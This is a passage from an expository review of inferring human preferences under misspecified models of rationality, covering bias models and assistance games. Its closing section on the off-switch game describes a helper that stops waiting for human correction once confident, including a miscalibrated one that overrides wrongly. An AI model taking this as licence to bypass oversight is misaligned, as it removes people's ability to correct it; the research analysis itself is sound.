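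The conflict between the two studies therefore comes partly from β. Chan and colleagues fixed it at 10, and a high β makes a program very confident about whatever the behaviour seems to show. Their main score was log loss, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer increases. Ghosal and colleagues measured the reward lost by acting on the average of the remaining reward functions, and overconfidence usually has less effect on that measure. The people Ghosal and colleagues simulated also chose with a β of 1 on top of the bias, so even the default program had the correct noise level. Apart from the noisy choosers, the people Chan and colleagues simulated always made the best choice according to their biased calculation.

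Neither group fitted β to the people simulated by Chan and colleagues, which would separate these causes. From their results, I think fixing β at 10 probably explains much of why inference could do worse than the prior, but little of the advantage of knowing the bias, since that advantage often remained after β was fitted.

### Which errors leave the conclusion intact

These experiments cover a few biases in small simulated worlds. Theorists have asked more generally how far a person can depart from the assumed model before the inferred preferences go wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no model of a person will ever be completely right outside very narrow domains, so it matters whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward function.

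*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, uses two standards of success. The looser standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter standard requires it to rank every possible policy in the same order. Skalse and Abate assume that the observer has unlimited data and so knows the person's policy exactly.

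The model of a perfectly rational person tolerates no errors under either standard. The Boltzmann model does much better under the looser one. It yields the correct optimal policies for anyone who takes the best action most often in every state and every other action at least occasionally, even if the person's mistakes don't follow an exponential curve. The friend by the coffee machine doesn't meet this condition, because she makes coffee more often even when she wants tea.

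Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β, and the maximum-entropy model only to a wrong weight on its bonus for randomness.

A wrong β did a lot of damage at the start of this section, but it is harmless here because the theorem allows unlimited data and reward functions of any scale. Only the product of β and the rewards matters, so a helper that assumes a β of 5 will eventually conclude that the friend prefers tea by 0.2 instead of 1, which still puts the drinks in the right order. In the opening example, the helper had seen one step, and both of its candidate reward functions had a gap of 1, so it could not correct the scale.

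Errors about the discount factor or the transition rule are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if either is wrong, none of the three models can guarantee even the correct optimal policies. Suppose the friend discounts by 0.99 a minute and the helper assumes 0.98. The helper could infer that she gets a reward of 980 for stepping to the left counter and −1,000 for leaving it a minute later. With a discount factor of 0.98, these cancel, so they don't affect how well the reward function fits her behaviour. With her actual factor of 0.99, they add up to −10, which would be a strong reason to stay away from the kettle.

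Most analysts would reject such a strange reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance could avoid the problem, but the analyst then has to be sure that the true one is not among them.

### Whether small errors stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and error in the reward function by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

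When actions can take any value in a range, such as how much milk to pour, a small error in the model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred parameters. For any set of recorded actions and any limit on the model's error, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within the limit but the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half of the largest possible.

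Suppose the friend likes her tea almost black but is oddly drawn to pouring one particular, very large amount of milk. If the helper's only record is of her pouring that amount, it will conclude that she loves milk. The range of amounts that attracts her can be so narrow that her behaviour as a whole barely differs from the helper's model of her. But then she will rarely pour an amount in that range, so the helper is unlikely to have only that record. Hong and colleagues point this out and consider the case unlikely in practice.

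The encouraging result needs an extra condition, strong log-concavity. The logarithm of the probability of each action, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2 / c) · average divergence between the person and the model

where the divergence is averaged over the states that the person visits. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward function. For short-sighted people and for people with false beliefs about what their actions do, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence itself can grow no faster than in proportion to the bias.

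Roughly, the condition means that once an action has become less attractive as a parameter rises, it can't become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in a 3-by-3 grid, where going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Ordinary planning can therefore break the condition even when the person does nothing odd.

Even where the condition holds, the limit can be too loose to be useful. For a choice between two drinks at β = 1, the curvature is the product of the two drinks' probabilities. If the friend might prefer tea by as much as 10, c is at most about 0.00005, and the formula multiplies the model's error by about 44,000.

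Skalse and Abate (2024) make two further objections in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of error, because doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without changing any preference, while reversing the sign of very small rewards barely changes the parameters but reverses every preference.

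Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and close to 1 when they are nearly opposite. They prove that if a person's policy changes smoothly with her rewards, as it does under noisy rationality, then limiting the error in the policy, however strictly, does not guarantee a distance below 1.

The proof also covers people whose preferences are very weak. If the friend prefers tea by 0.02, she steps towards the kettle 50.5% of the time, and if she prefers coffee by 0.02, she does so 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point in these probabilities is enough to reverse the inferred preference. The reversal counts as a very large error because the distance doesn't depend on how strong preferences are, even though she would barely mind getting the wrong drink.

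Small errors can matter more for options she rarely chooses. Suppose tea is worth 10 to her, coffee 1 and water 0. At β = 1, she has coffee about once in 8,000 times and water about once in 22,000. Few data sets would show whether she prefers coffee to water, but the helper needs to know as soon as the tea runs out.

In addition to these theorems about what could happen, Hong and colleagues tested what happens in practice. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could settle for a nearby reward of 1 or take a riskier route to a goal worth 3. The person either underestimated how slippery the floor was or was too short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the program tried to infer where the pad was. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines and others were still learning. In every case, small errors in the model of the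 person led to small errors in the inferred reward function.

The researchers also collected games from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a behaviour-cloning network on the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the program a series of human models, ranging from a nearly perfect player to the clone. The closer the model was to the clone, the more accurately the program located the pad.

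This is the most direct evidence that better human models lead to better inferences, but it is limited. The program had to infer only one number, and each model in the series was a mixture of perfect play and the correct model of the person. A researcher trying to improve a human model doesn't have the correct one to mix in, and may fix one bias while getting another wrong.

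## Modelling the ways people depart from rationality

A helper that models how a person tends to go wrong can allow for those mistakes when it interprets her actions. Researchers have therefore built specific failings into their models of people. Most of these models keep the Boltzmann formula and change its inputs, such as what the person believes or how much she plans before acting.

### Temptation and false beliefs

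Suppose a salad at a café is worth 10 to the friend, and a doughnut from a shop on the way is worth 6. She discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of something t minutes away by 1 + t. At home, she is five minutes from the shop and seven from the café, so the doughnut counts for 6/6 = 1 and the salad for 10/8 = 1.25, and she sets off for the salad. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for 6 and the salad, now two minutes away, for 10/3, or about 3.3, so she goes in.

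If a friend gives in to temptation at a doughnut shop, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she prefers doughnuts. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built planners that model people like her and used Bayes' rule to infer preferences, beliefs and biases together. They distinguish naive people, who don't foresee that they will change their minds, from sophisticated people, who do. A sophisticated friend might take a longer road to avoid the shop. That detour makes no sense if she simply prefers doughnuts, so it is good evidence of temptation.

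A single visit to the doughnut shop is much weaker evidence. She may like doughnuts best, she may have given in to temptation, or she may wrongly believe that the café is closed. All three explanations remain possible until she does something that distinguishes between them.

Evans and colleagues also showed people the same choices and asked what the chooser preferred. The participants explained some choices by temptation or ignorance, which matched the model's inferences. As with the maze experiments, this is evidence about how observers reason, not about the people they observe.

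### Attitudes to risk

People offered a certain $100 or an 80% chance of $130 tend to take the $100, although the gamble pays $104 on average. If a dollar is always worth the same to them, noisy rationality can't predict this, because at any positive β the probability of choosing the gamble is above 50%.

Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, replaced the average reward in the robot's human model with cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice from behavioural economics. The theory distorts both the amounts and the probabilities. With the values that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992, an 80% chance is weighted as about 61%, and this change alone lowers the gamble's value to about $79.

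This model predicted people's risky choices better than noisy rationality did in user studies that included a driving task and stacking cups with a robot arm, and robots that used it worked with people more safely and efficiently. Prospect theory has more adjustable parameters than the Boltzmann formula, so it should fit the data somewhat better anyway. The better collaboration is stronger evidence for the model, because a closer fit to old choices would not by itself have helped the robot.

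### Wrong beliefs about how things work

A person can also plan well but be mistaken about what her actions do. Suppose the friend thinks the hob is weak, so she turns it to 8 to get golden pancakes, and they burn. A helper that assumes she understands the hob will infer that she likes them dark. If the helper knows what she believes, it can infer that she wants them golden and turn the hob down to 5.

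Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, modelled people as noisily rational within such a mistaken picture. They compute the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ p̂(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))

where p̂ is the transition rule the person believes in and V is the value she expects from the next state. To find p̂, they first watch her do tasks whose rewards they already know. If someone has asked the friend for golden pancakes and she still turns the hob to 8, the helper learns what she thinks 8 does.

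One known task isn't enough, because the program could explain whatever she did by supposing that she thinks every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues deal with this by using several tasks and by assuming that she expects only results that some action could really produce from where she is.

They tested the method on simulated people with badly mistaken beliefs in a grid world. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL failed to recover the rewards, but it succeeded once it used the beliefs the program had learned from the known tasks. A rival method that tried to learn the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach.

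Twelve people then played the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites. The program looked for the physics under which their play would have made the most sense, and found a slower version of the game. To assist a player, it worked out where each command would have taken the lander in the slower game, then issued the command that would come closest to that result in the real one. With this help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

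Reddy and colleagues treat this improvement as a reason for confidence in the beliefs they inferred. I give it less weight, because the assistance cut the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower lander is easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity. The researchers also mention that people might understand the physics but plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much thought.

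### Planning in routines

People often plan by choosing among things they already know how to do. Someone crossing a city might consider taking a taxi or walking but never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if cycling would be fastest. If she takes the taxi, an observer who assumes she considered every option could conclude that she likes sitting in taxis.

Cundy and Filan model such a person as choosing noisily among routines as well as single actions. She carries out a familiar routine more reliably than she chooses between routines, so the model uses a higher β for the steps within a routine. The observer sees only the steps and must add up the probabilities of every combination of routines that could have produced them.

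They tested this on a simulated taxi driver in a 5-by-5 grid, where entering a square carried a penalty of 1, except for up to five squares that carried none. That allowed about 6.7 million reward functions. The driver reached some destinations by way of a familiar square nearby, which was sensible but not the best route. An ordinary Bayesian program gave the true reward function a lower probability after every journey, while a program that included the driver's routines did not. Even with only a rough description of the possible routines, the second program gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55 after five journeys, compared with less than 0.03 for the ordinary program.

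The test on real people used thousands of games of Wikispeedia, in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The program used the first few clicks to predict which of two articles was the target. The other was a random article at the same distance from the player's current page. Modelling routines raised the program's accuracy from 62% to 66%. Cundy and Filan call this a large boost, which is fair only relative to the 50% that guessing would score.

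In the best-fitting model, players could navigate expertly to about 150 familiar pages, such as "United States" and "Europe". A list of that length is possible because the game has a fixed set of pages. The number of combinations of routines grows exponentially with the number of destinations, so the method soon becomes too slow for longer or more open-ended behaviour.

### Things people don't notice

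A person may also plan well for the things she notices and ignore the rest. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) assumes that she picks a few objects to attend to, then plans as if nothing else were there. She is more likely to attend to an object if doing so improves the result of her plan. Attending to each object takes 1 unit of effort, and a bias λ makes some kinds of object easier or harder to notice.

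Suppose a driver gets 100 for reaching her destination, loses 100 and ends the trip if she hits a parked car, and slips sideways 40% of the time on ice. With λ = −10 for ice, she will probably notice a patch only if noticing it is worth more than about 11 to her. She therefore avoids a patch beside parked cars but ignores one where a slip would do little harm. With λ = −100, noticing a patch has to be worth more than 101. Crashing leaves her about 200 worse off than arriving, and she slips only 40% of the time, so noticing a patch is worth at most about 80 on average, and she drives over both patches.

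Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 such drivers and estimated the biases from 125 trips each. They recovered the biases about ice and traffic cones well. The bias about parked cars was harder to estimate because ignoring a parked car has such bad consequences that drivers with quite different biases all tend to notice it. The method may therefore be worst at measuring inattention to the things that matter most.

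They also asked whether a reward function could explain the inattentive driver without reference to attention. They let an IRL program add a bonus for driving on ice, and another for driving on ice between cones. The fitted driver was noisier than the original and sometimes failed to arrive. It also mainly used one of two icy gaps, whereas the original driver used both about equally. The comparison favours the new method, since the data came from its own model of attention, but it shows that changing the rewards can't always make up for a wrong planner.

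The researchers then scaled the method up to traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, and recovered the biases of 215 simulated inattentive drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. Only the other cars followed paths that real drivers had taken. In all these tests, the researchers also gave the program what the driver wanted, which a helper usually has to infer. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

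### People who are still finding out what they like

All these models assume that the person knows what she wants. Someone new to films may watch a bit of everything before she settles on thrillers, and a recommender that assumes her early choices reflect her tastes will misjudge her. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from a person's choices while she is still learning what she wants.

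They start with a weak assumption, that her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn which option is best simply by assuming that she wants whatever she chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on this rule loses at most 1 more in total than she does.

In general, the observer can't learn anything else. For example, a friend who drinks tea every day doesn't show how strongly she prefers it or how she ranks the other drinks.

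Abdel Sadek and colleagues can infer more about the preferences of someone who chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimates of each option's value, which gradually approach the truth. The observer counts how often she takes each option and inverts the formula to infer how she values them. Her early choices distort the counts, but later ones outnumber them.

Suppose the friend prefers tea by 1 but doesn't know it yet, and picks at random for the first 20 mornings. After that she makes tea 73% of the time. After 100 mornings in all, she has made tea about 68.5% of the time, and the observer estimates that she prefers it by 0.78. After 1,000 mornings the estimate is 0.98. The guarantee is weakest when she rarely chooses some of the options. The observer also has to know β.

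These results are theorems, with no simulations or experiments on people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also admit that the Boltzmann learner is an odd model of limited human thinking, because she would have to learn the value of every action perfectly to end up choosing exactly by the formula.

### Learning the bias from data

The methods described so far require the modeller to specify the bias. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn it instead. They trained a neural network to act as the person's planner, turning rewards into actions that matched her behaviour as closely as possible, and then used the network to infer her rewards.

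The impossibility theorem described earlier means that behaviour alone can't reveal both what a person wants and how they plan, so the method needs a further assumption. In one version, the program is given the rewards for some of the tasks, as in Reddy and colleagues' method. The other version assumes that the person is close to optimal, so the network starts out as a good planner and training only adjusts it.

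With simulated people in grid worlds, learning the planner could give slightly better results than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates planning, and using one in place of an exact planner lost much more accuracy than learning the planner gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need a middle ground between learning from data and building in what we know about human biases. Better networks should reduce the planning error, but they would still need the extra assumption.

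Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object both to listing biases and to learning them without constraints. Any list may leave out an important bias, and an unconstrained learner has no basis for judging which errors are plausible. They propose resource rationality as a constraint, assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. For example, people would fall back on habit when planning takes too much time or attention, and the helper would give more weight to choices they had thought about for longer. The attention model above is one example of this approach.

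Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may avoid the problem of telling preferences from errors. I think it only reduces the problem. The constraint rules out the anti-rational planner, since nobody would spend effort on finding the worst option, but it doesn't rule out a reward function that rewards exactly what the person does.

### Mistakes that repeat

A helper can also leave the cause of a mistake open and assume only that people are consistent. Someone walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. Noisy rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as a new draw. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the noise once, to the person's whole policy:

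P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the average total reward of policy π. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but whichever policy she has, she keeps it. Her past actions therefore help to predict her later ones. Another parameter, α, sets how much policies vary their actions at random. At low values, most people do the same thing each time they are in the same situation.

Take a helper that knows the friend wants tea, which is worth 1 more to her than coffee. With β = 1 and α = 0.2, the two approaches give these predictions:

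| Mornings in a row on which she has made coffee | Chance of coffee next, with noise on each choice | Chance of coffee next, with noise on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 33% |
| 1 | 27% | 79% |
| 4 | 27% | 95% |

In realistic tasks there are too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a string of random numbers as an extra input, so that each string produces a different policy. The training favours policies that do well and differ from one another. They then generate 50,000 simulated players and train a second network to predict a player's next action from what that player has done so far. The method requires a known reward function but no recordings of people.

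They tested the predictions on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. Noisy rationality predicted the players no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution had only one game of about three minutes to adapt to each player, but it did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which had trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchens.

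The contrast is smaller than it seems, because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing, and a model could score well by predicting that. For this reason, even a version with no information about the reward initially seemed to rival the full method. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the "stay" actions, that version did badly and noisy rationality improved, but the policy distribution still predicted people's actions better than noisy rationality did.

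They also trained artificial partners for the game. Those trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with noisy rationality, but the "human" they played with was a behaviour-cloned network. Partners that could remember the human's earlier actions did little better than partners that couldn't, even though the model's main advantage is that past actions help to predict later ones.

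### Admitting that the model has failed

A robot that only needs to stay out of someone's way doesn't need to know what kind of mistake she makes. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac and colleagues (2018) let the robot revise β as it watches. If the person does something unlikely under the model, the robot lowers β and its predictions spread out.

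Suppose a helper expects the friend to walk to the kettle. It considers β = 5 and β = 0 equally likely, so it gives a 75% probability that her next step will be towards the kettle. She steps the other way, which had a probability of 0.7% at β = 5 and 50% at β = 0. The helper now gives β = 5 a probability of only 1.3%, and gives a 51% probability that her next step will be towards the kettle. She would have to take seven steps towards the kettle before the helper considered β = 5 more likely than β = 0.

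Fisac and colleagues demonstrated this with a small drone flying around a walking person. If she swerves to avoid something missing from the drone's model, its predictions of her path soon become less certain and it gives her more room, without having to work out why she swerved. This works well for avoiding collisions, but a helper that has to choose a drink can't respond by keeping its distance. A low β also means that the helper learns little from what she does next, even when her behaviour was surprising because she had changed her mind.

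### Habit or preference

With a more flexible model, the helper can also mistake real preferences for errors. Suppose the helper starts with even odds that the friend wants tea or coffee, and she makes coffee four mornings in a row. If the model puts noise on each choice, the odds that she wants coffee rise to 55 to 1. If it puts noise on the policy, as in the table above, they rise to 2.0 to 1 after the first morning and only 2.5 to 1 after the fourth.

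The cautious answer is right if she has a habit, or if someone has swapped the labels on the tins. But if she simply likes coffee, the helper will never be sure. Even after years of coffee the odds stay below 2.7 to 1, or 73%. (These figures value a policy by a single morning. If its value covers more mornings, a bad habit costs more and is therefore less likely, so the limit is higher.)

The other models carry the same risk. The person who takes the certain $100 may need that much for the rent, and a robot that treats her caution as a bias might gamble with her money. The friend may have walked past the doughnut shop intending to decide at the door. A robot that assumes noisy rationality makes the opposite error and gives a person more of whatever she did, including what she regrets. I think wrongly correcting a person is often worse, because a robot that attributes her choices to bias may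 also attribute her complaints to bias.

Corrections for irrationality are safest when they rely on evidence from outside the choice being interpreted. Reddy and colleagues knew where each player was trying to land before they inferred the player's beliefs. Similarly, if a person takes a detour to avoid a doughnut shop, that is evidence of temptation that doesn't depend on what she does when she is inside. Without such evidence, adding biases to a model will usually improve its fit to the behaviour, so a better fit is only weak evidence that the helper has understood what she wants.

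### Whether wants fit in a reward function

These models change the planner but still represent what the person wants with a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is also a mistake. A reward that depends only on the present situation can't represent the wish to keep a promise, unless the description of that situation includes the promise. People also face options they can't rank. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country at serious risk of poverty and moving to a secure one without political freedom. She may think neither is better, but also not think they are equally good.

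Noisy rationality cannot represent this. If she leans each way half the time, the model implies that the two countries have the same value for her, and that an improvement worth 1 to either would make her lean towards it 73% of the time at β = 1. But she may be just as torn after hearing that wages in one of them are slightly higher. The helper would then wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about wages.

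Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons, which a reward function leaves out. Suppose two friends always order the vegetarian dish, one for the sake of animals and the other for her health. One reward function may fit both until a restaurant offers a vegetarian dish fried in a lot of butter. In the proposed alternative, a person first judges her options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against each other where she can, and finally acts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply the meaning of concepts such as "helpful", but they offer this as a research programme and haven't tested it.

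The best reply to these objections is that a reward function is useful because it leaves so much out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it is valuable partly because it is compact, and that a long list of comparisons would give a machine little guidance in a new situation. A modeller can also answer some of the objections within the usual framework, by recording promises in the state or by giving health and animal welfare separate weights. A richer account of motivation is also harder to infer, because more reward functions fit the same behaviour.

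This reply works well for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept reward functions there, as long as people are willing to trade their values off against each other. A reward function is probably good enough for a helper that makes breakfast. But an assistant that advises someone on whether to emigrate needs to be able to represent that she can't rank the options. Otherwise it will invent a ranking and base its advice on that.

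## Helping while still learning the goal: assistance games

In most of the work described so far, a machine infers a reward function from recorded behaviour before it acts. Assistance games describe situations where the machine has to act while it is still unsure of the goal, such as a helper at the kitchen counter that doesn't yet know whether the friend wants tea or coffee.

### The rules of the game

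Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for two players, a human and a robot. It consists of:

- a set of states S, such as who is standing where and whether the water is hot
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and another for the robot, A_R
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which depends on what both players do
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, such as "wants tea" and "wants coffee"
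- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share
- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ) and a discount factor γ

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and θ. The human sees both, while the robot sees only the state and knows how likely each value of θ was. In every round, both players look at the current state and choose an action. Each then sees what the other did, both receive the same reward, and the game moves to its next state. The robot's choices can depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, which could reveal θ.

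The best pair of policies is the one with the highest

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

where E stands for the average over the possible values of θ and over everything left to chance.

This setup avoids a problem with copying a learned reward function into a robot. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee for itself. In the game, the robot's objective is always to maximize the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns θ. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell described the two players as sharing a goal but differing in what they know about it. The shared reward also gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, as the next section explains.

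### When the person ignores the helper

Alan Fern and colleagues had studied a similar problem, which they called a hidden-goal Markov decision process. In it, the person's goal is a part of the state that the helper can't see, and the person is part of the helper's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a special case of their game. Their main change was to make the person a player, who can choose her actions based on what the helper will infer from them.

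Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the person follows any fixed policy, finding the helper's best response amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent can't see the whole state, so it keeps a probability for each possibility and updates these with every observation. Here θ is the hidden part of the state, and the person's actions are the observations.

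Solving an assistance game requires looking several steps ahead. In the earlier example, the right drink was worth 10, the wrong one 0, and making both 8. With even odds at the start and a β of 1, the helper makes both drinks whether it acts immediately or first watches the friend take one step, so watching a single step doesn't help.

If the helper watches two steps, there is a 61% chance that both go the same way. It is then 88% sure which drink the person wants and makes only that one, for an expected value of 8.8. If the steps differ, it makes both drinks. The average value is 8.49, so watching two steps is worthwhile if the delay reduces the value by less than 0.49. A helper that only compared acting now with watching one more step would miss this.

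### Planning for both players at once

The problem is much harder when the friend also adapts to the helper, because each player's best policy depends on the other's. In a general cooperative game where the players see different things, each has to reason about everything the other may have seen. The known methods for solving such games take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier because the players share all information except θ, which only the human knows. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see. Each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "go to the kettle if you want tea, and stand still if you want coffee". The human applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator uses her action to update the probability of each θ.

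The coordinator is a single agent facing a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states. A kitchen with a million states and a dozen possible dishes gives 12 million hidden states. It also follows that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

What the robot learns from an action depends on the friend's whole rule for choosing actions, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this as a distinctive feature of assistance games. If the friend would go to the kettle only for tea, the robot can infer from a step toward it that she wants tea. But if she would go there for either drink, because both need hot water, the robot can't tell from that step which one she wants.

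A coordinator can pick any rule and have both players follow it, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real players can't agree on their policies in advance. When several pairs of policies are equally good, a person and a robot may each follow their half of a different pair. A robot that has computed a best pair may therefore still work badly with people.

The coordinator also has an enormous number of rules to choose from. With five human actions and a dozen dishes there are 5¹², or about 244 million, and with five robot actions there are 1.2 billion combinations to consider in each round. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid this search. The planner works backwards from the end of the game, so when it considers a plan for the robot, it already knows how the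 robot would respond to each thing the human might do. The human knows θ, so the planner can calculate what each of her actions is worth to her:

Q_H(s, a_H) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · V(s′ after a_H)

Here s includes θ, and V is the value of continuing the robot's plan after she takes that action. A rational human takes the action with the highest Q_H, so the planner can work out her choice for each dish separately. This takes 60 calculations for a given situation and robot plan, instead of a search through 244 million rules.

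Malik and colleagues tested this on a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know the recipe. They started with games that had only two ingredients. With three possible recipes, the older method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. For larger games, they combined their update with approximate planning and solved several, including one with about 10 billion states.

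The update also works for people who make mistakes. The planner replaces the highest Q_H with an average over what the person might do:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ_a_H π_H(a_H | Q_H) · Q_H(s, a_H)

π_H can be the Boltzmann formula or any other known rule that turns values into choices. This removes the assumption that the human is rational, but not the need for an accurate human model. A friend who uses the coffee machine because it is by the door doesn't fit, since her choice depends on more than the values. The values in the formula also take account of what the robot will do later. It therefore describes someone who knows how the robot will respond to each of her actions but still makes mistakes in choosing between them. I doubt that this describes many people who have just met a robot.

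### What the helper gains by learning as it acts

The usual alternative is reward learning, in which the machine first learns a reward function from feedback and then plans with it. Shah and colleagues compared reward learning with assistance, in which a single policy does both. They argued that the single policy can take account of how its actions affect what it will learn, and gave examples of useful behaviour that results.

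For example, a helper can start on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If it expects the friend to come downstairs in five minutes, it can boil the water now, since both drinks need it, and ask her later. A reward learner can't do this, because it has no reward function to plan with until it finishes learning, and once it starts planning, its plans don't allow for further learning.

An assistant can also judge whether a question is worth asking. If the right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, an honest answer lets the helper make one drink for a payoff of 10 instead of both for a payoff of 8, so asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to her is less than 2. If the wrong drink is worth 9.9, the answer adds only 0.05. A learner that asks to reduce its uncertainty about θ would ask in both cases.

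Some of these benefits are available without solving the full game. A common shortcut called Q_MDP scores each of the helper's actions by its average value over the goals that are still possible, assuming the true goal is about to become clear. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares this in a puzzle game with a helper that pursues one goal drawn at random according to its probability. When the quickest way to the likeliest goal would have made another goal unreachable, Q_MDP kept both reachable. In the kitchen, it wouldn't pour the last of the milk into a coffee while the friend might still want milk in her tea. However, in one problem where the program had inferred the goals wrongly, Q_MDP failed, while the random helper sometimes acted correctly by luck. Because of its assumption, Q_MDP also never waits or asks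 a question just to learn something.

I think reward learning keeps one advantage, because someone can inspect the learned reward function before a machine uses it. In an assistance game, the assistant's beliefs about θ change while it works, so there is no finished reward function to inspect.

### When to wait for a correction

Suppose the friend has left a cup on the counter and the helper is about to empty it into the sink. There is a 60% chance that she has finished with it. Emptying the cup is worth 1 to her if she has finished and −1 if she hasn't, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

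The helper could simply empty the cup, which is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Or it could reach for the cup, pause, and let her decide. If she always decides correctly, she allows it when clearing is worth 1 and stops it when it isn't, so waiting is worth 0.6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth

0.6 · (1 − p) − 0.4 · p = 0.6 − p

The helper should therefore wait if p is less than 0.4. At β = 1, the friend makes the wrong decision 27% of the time, and waiting is worth 0.33.

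Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this choice in 2017 as the off-switch game. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. They proved that if the human is rational, a robot that is unsure of her reward never does worse by waiting, provided that waiting doesn't itself reduce the reward. It usually does better, because her decision contains information that the robot lacks. A robot that was certain about her reward would gain nothing by waiting, even if she never made mistakes.

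The helper has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. If it is more than 50% sure that clearing the cup is right, it does better by waiting only if the friend's chance of error is smaller than the chance that clearing the cup is wrong. At 95% confidence, waiting is better only if the friend is wrong less than 5% of the time. If the friend's β is 1, the helper stops waiting once it is more than 73% sure.

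This is sensible if the helper's confidence is justified, since she would then lose more through her own mistakes than through the helper's. But the helper also has to be right about how often she makes mistakes. Suppose it is 75% sure about the cup and thinks she is wrong 30% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. It will empty the cup, for an average payoff of 0.5, although waiting would have averaged 0.7.

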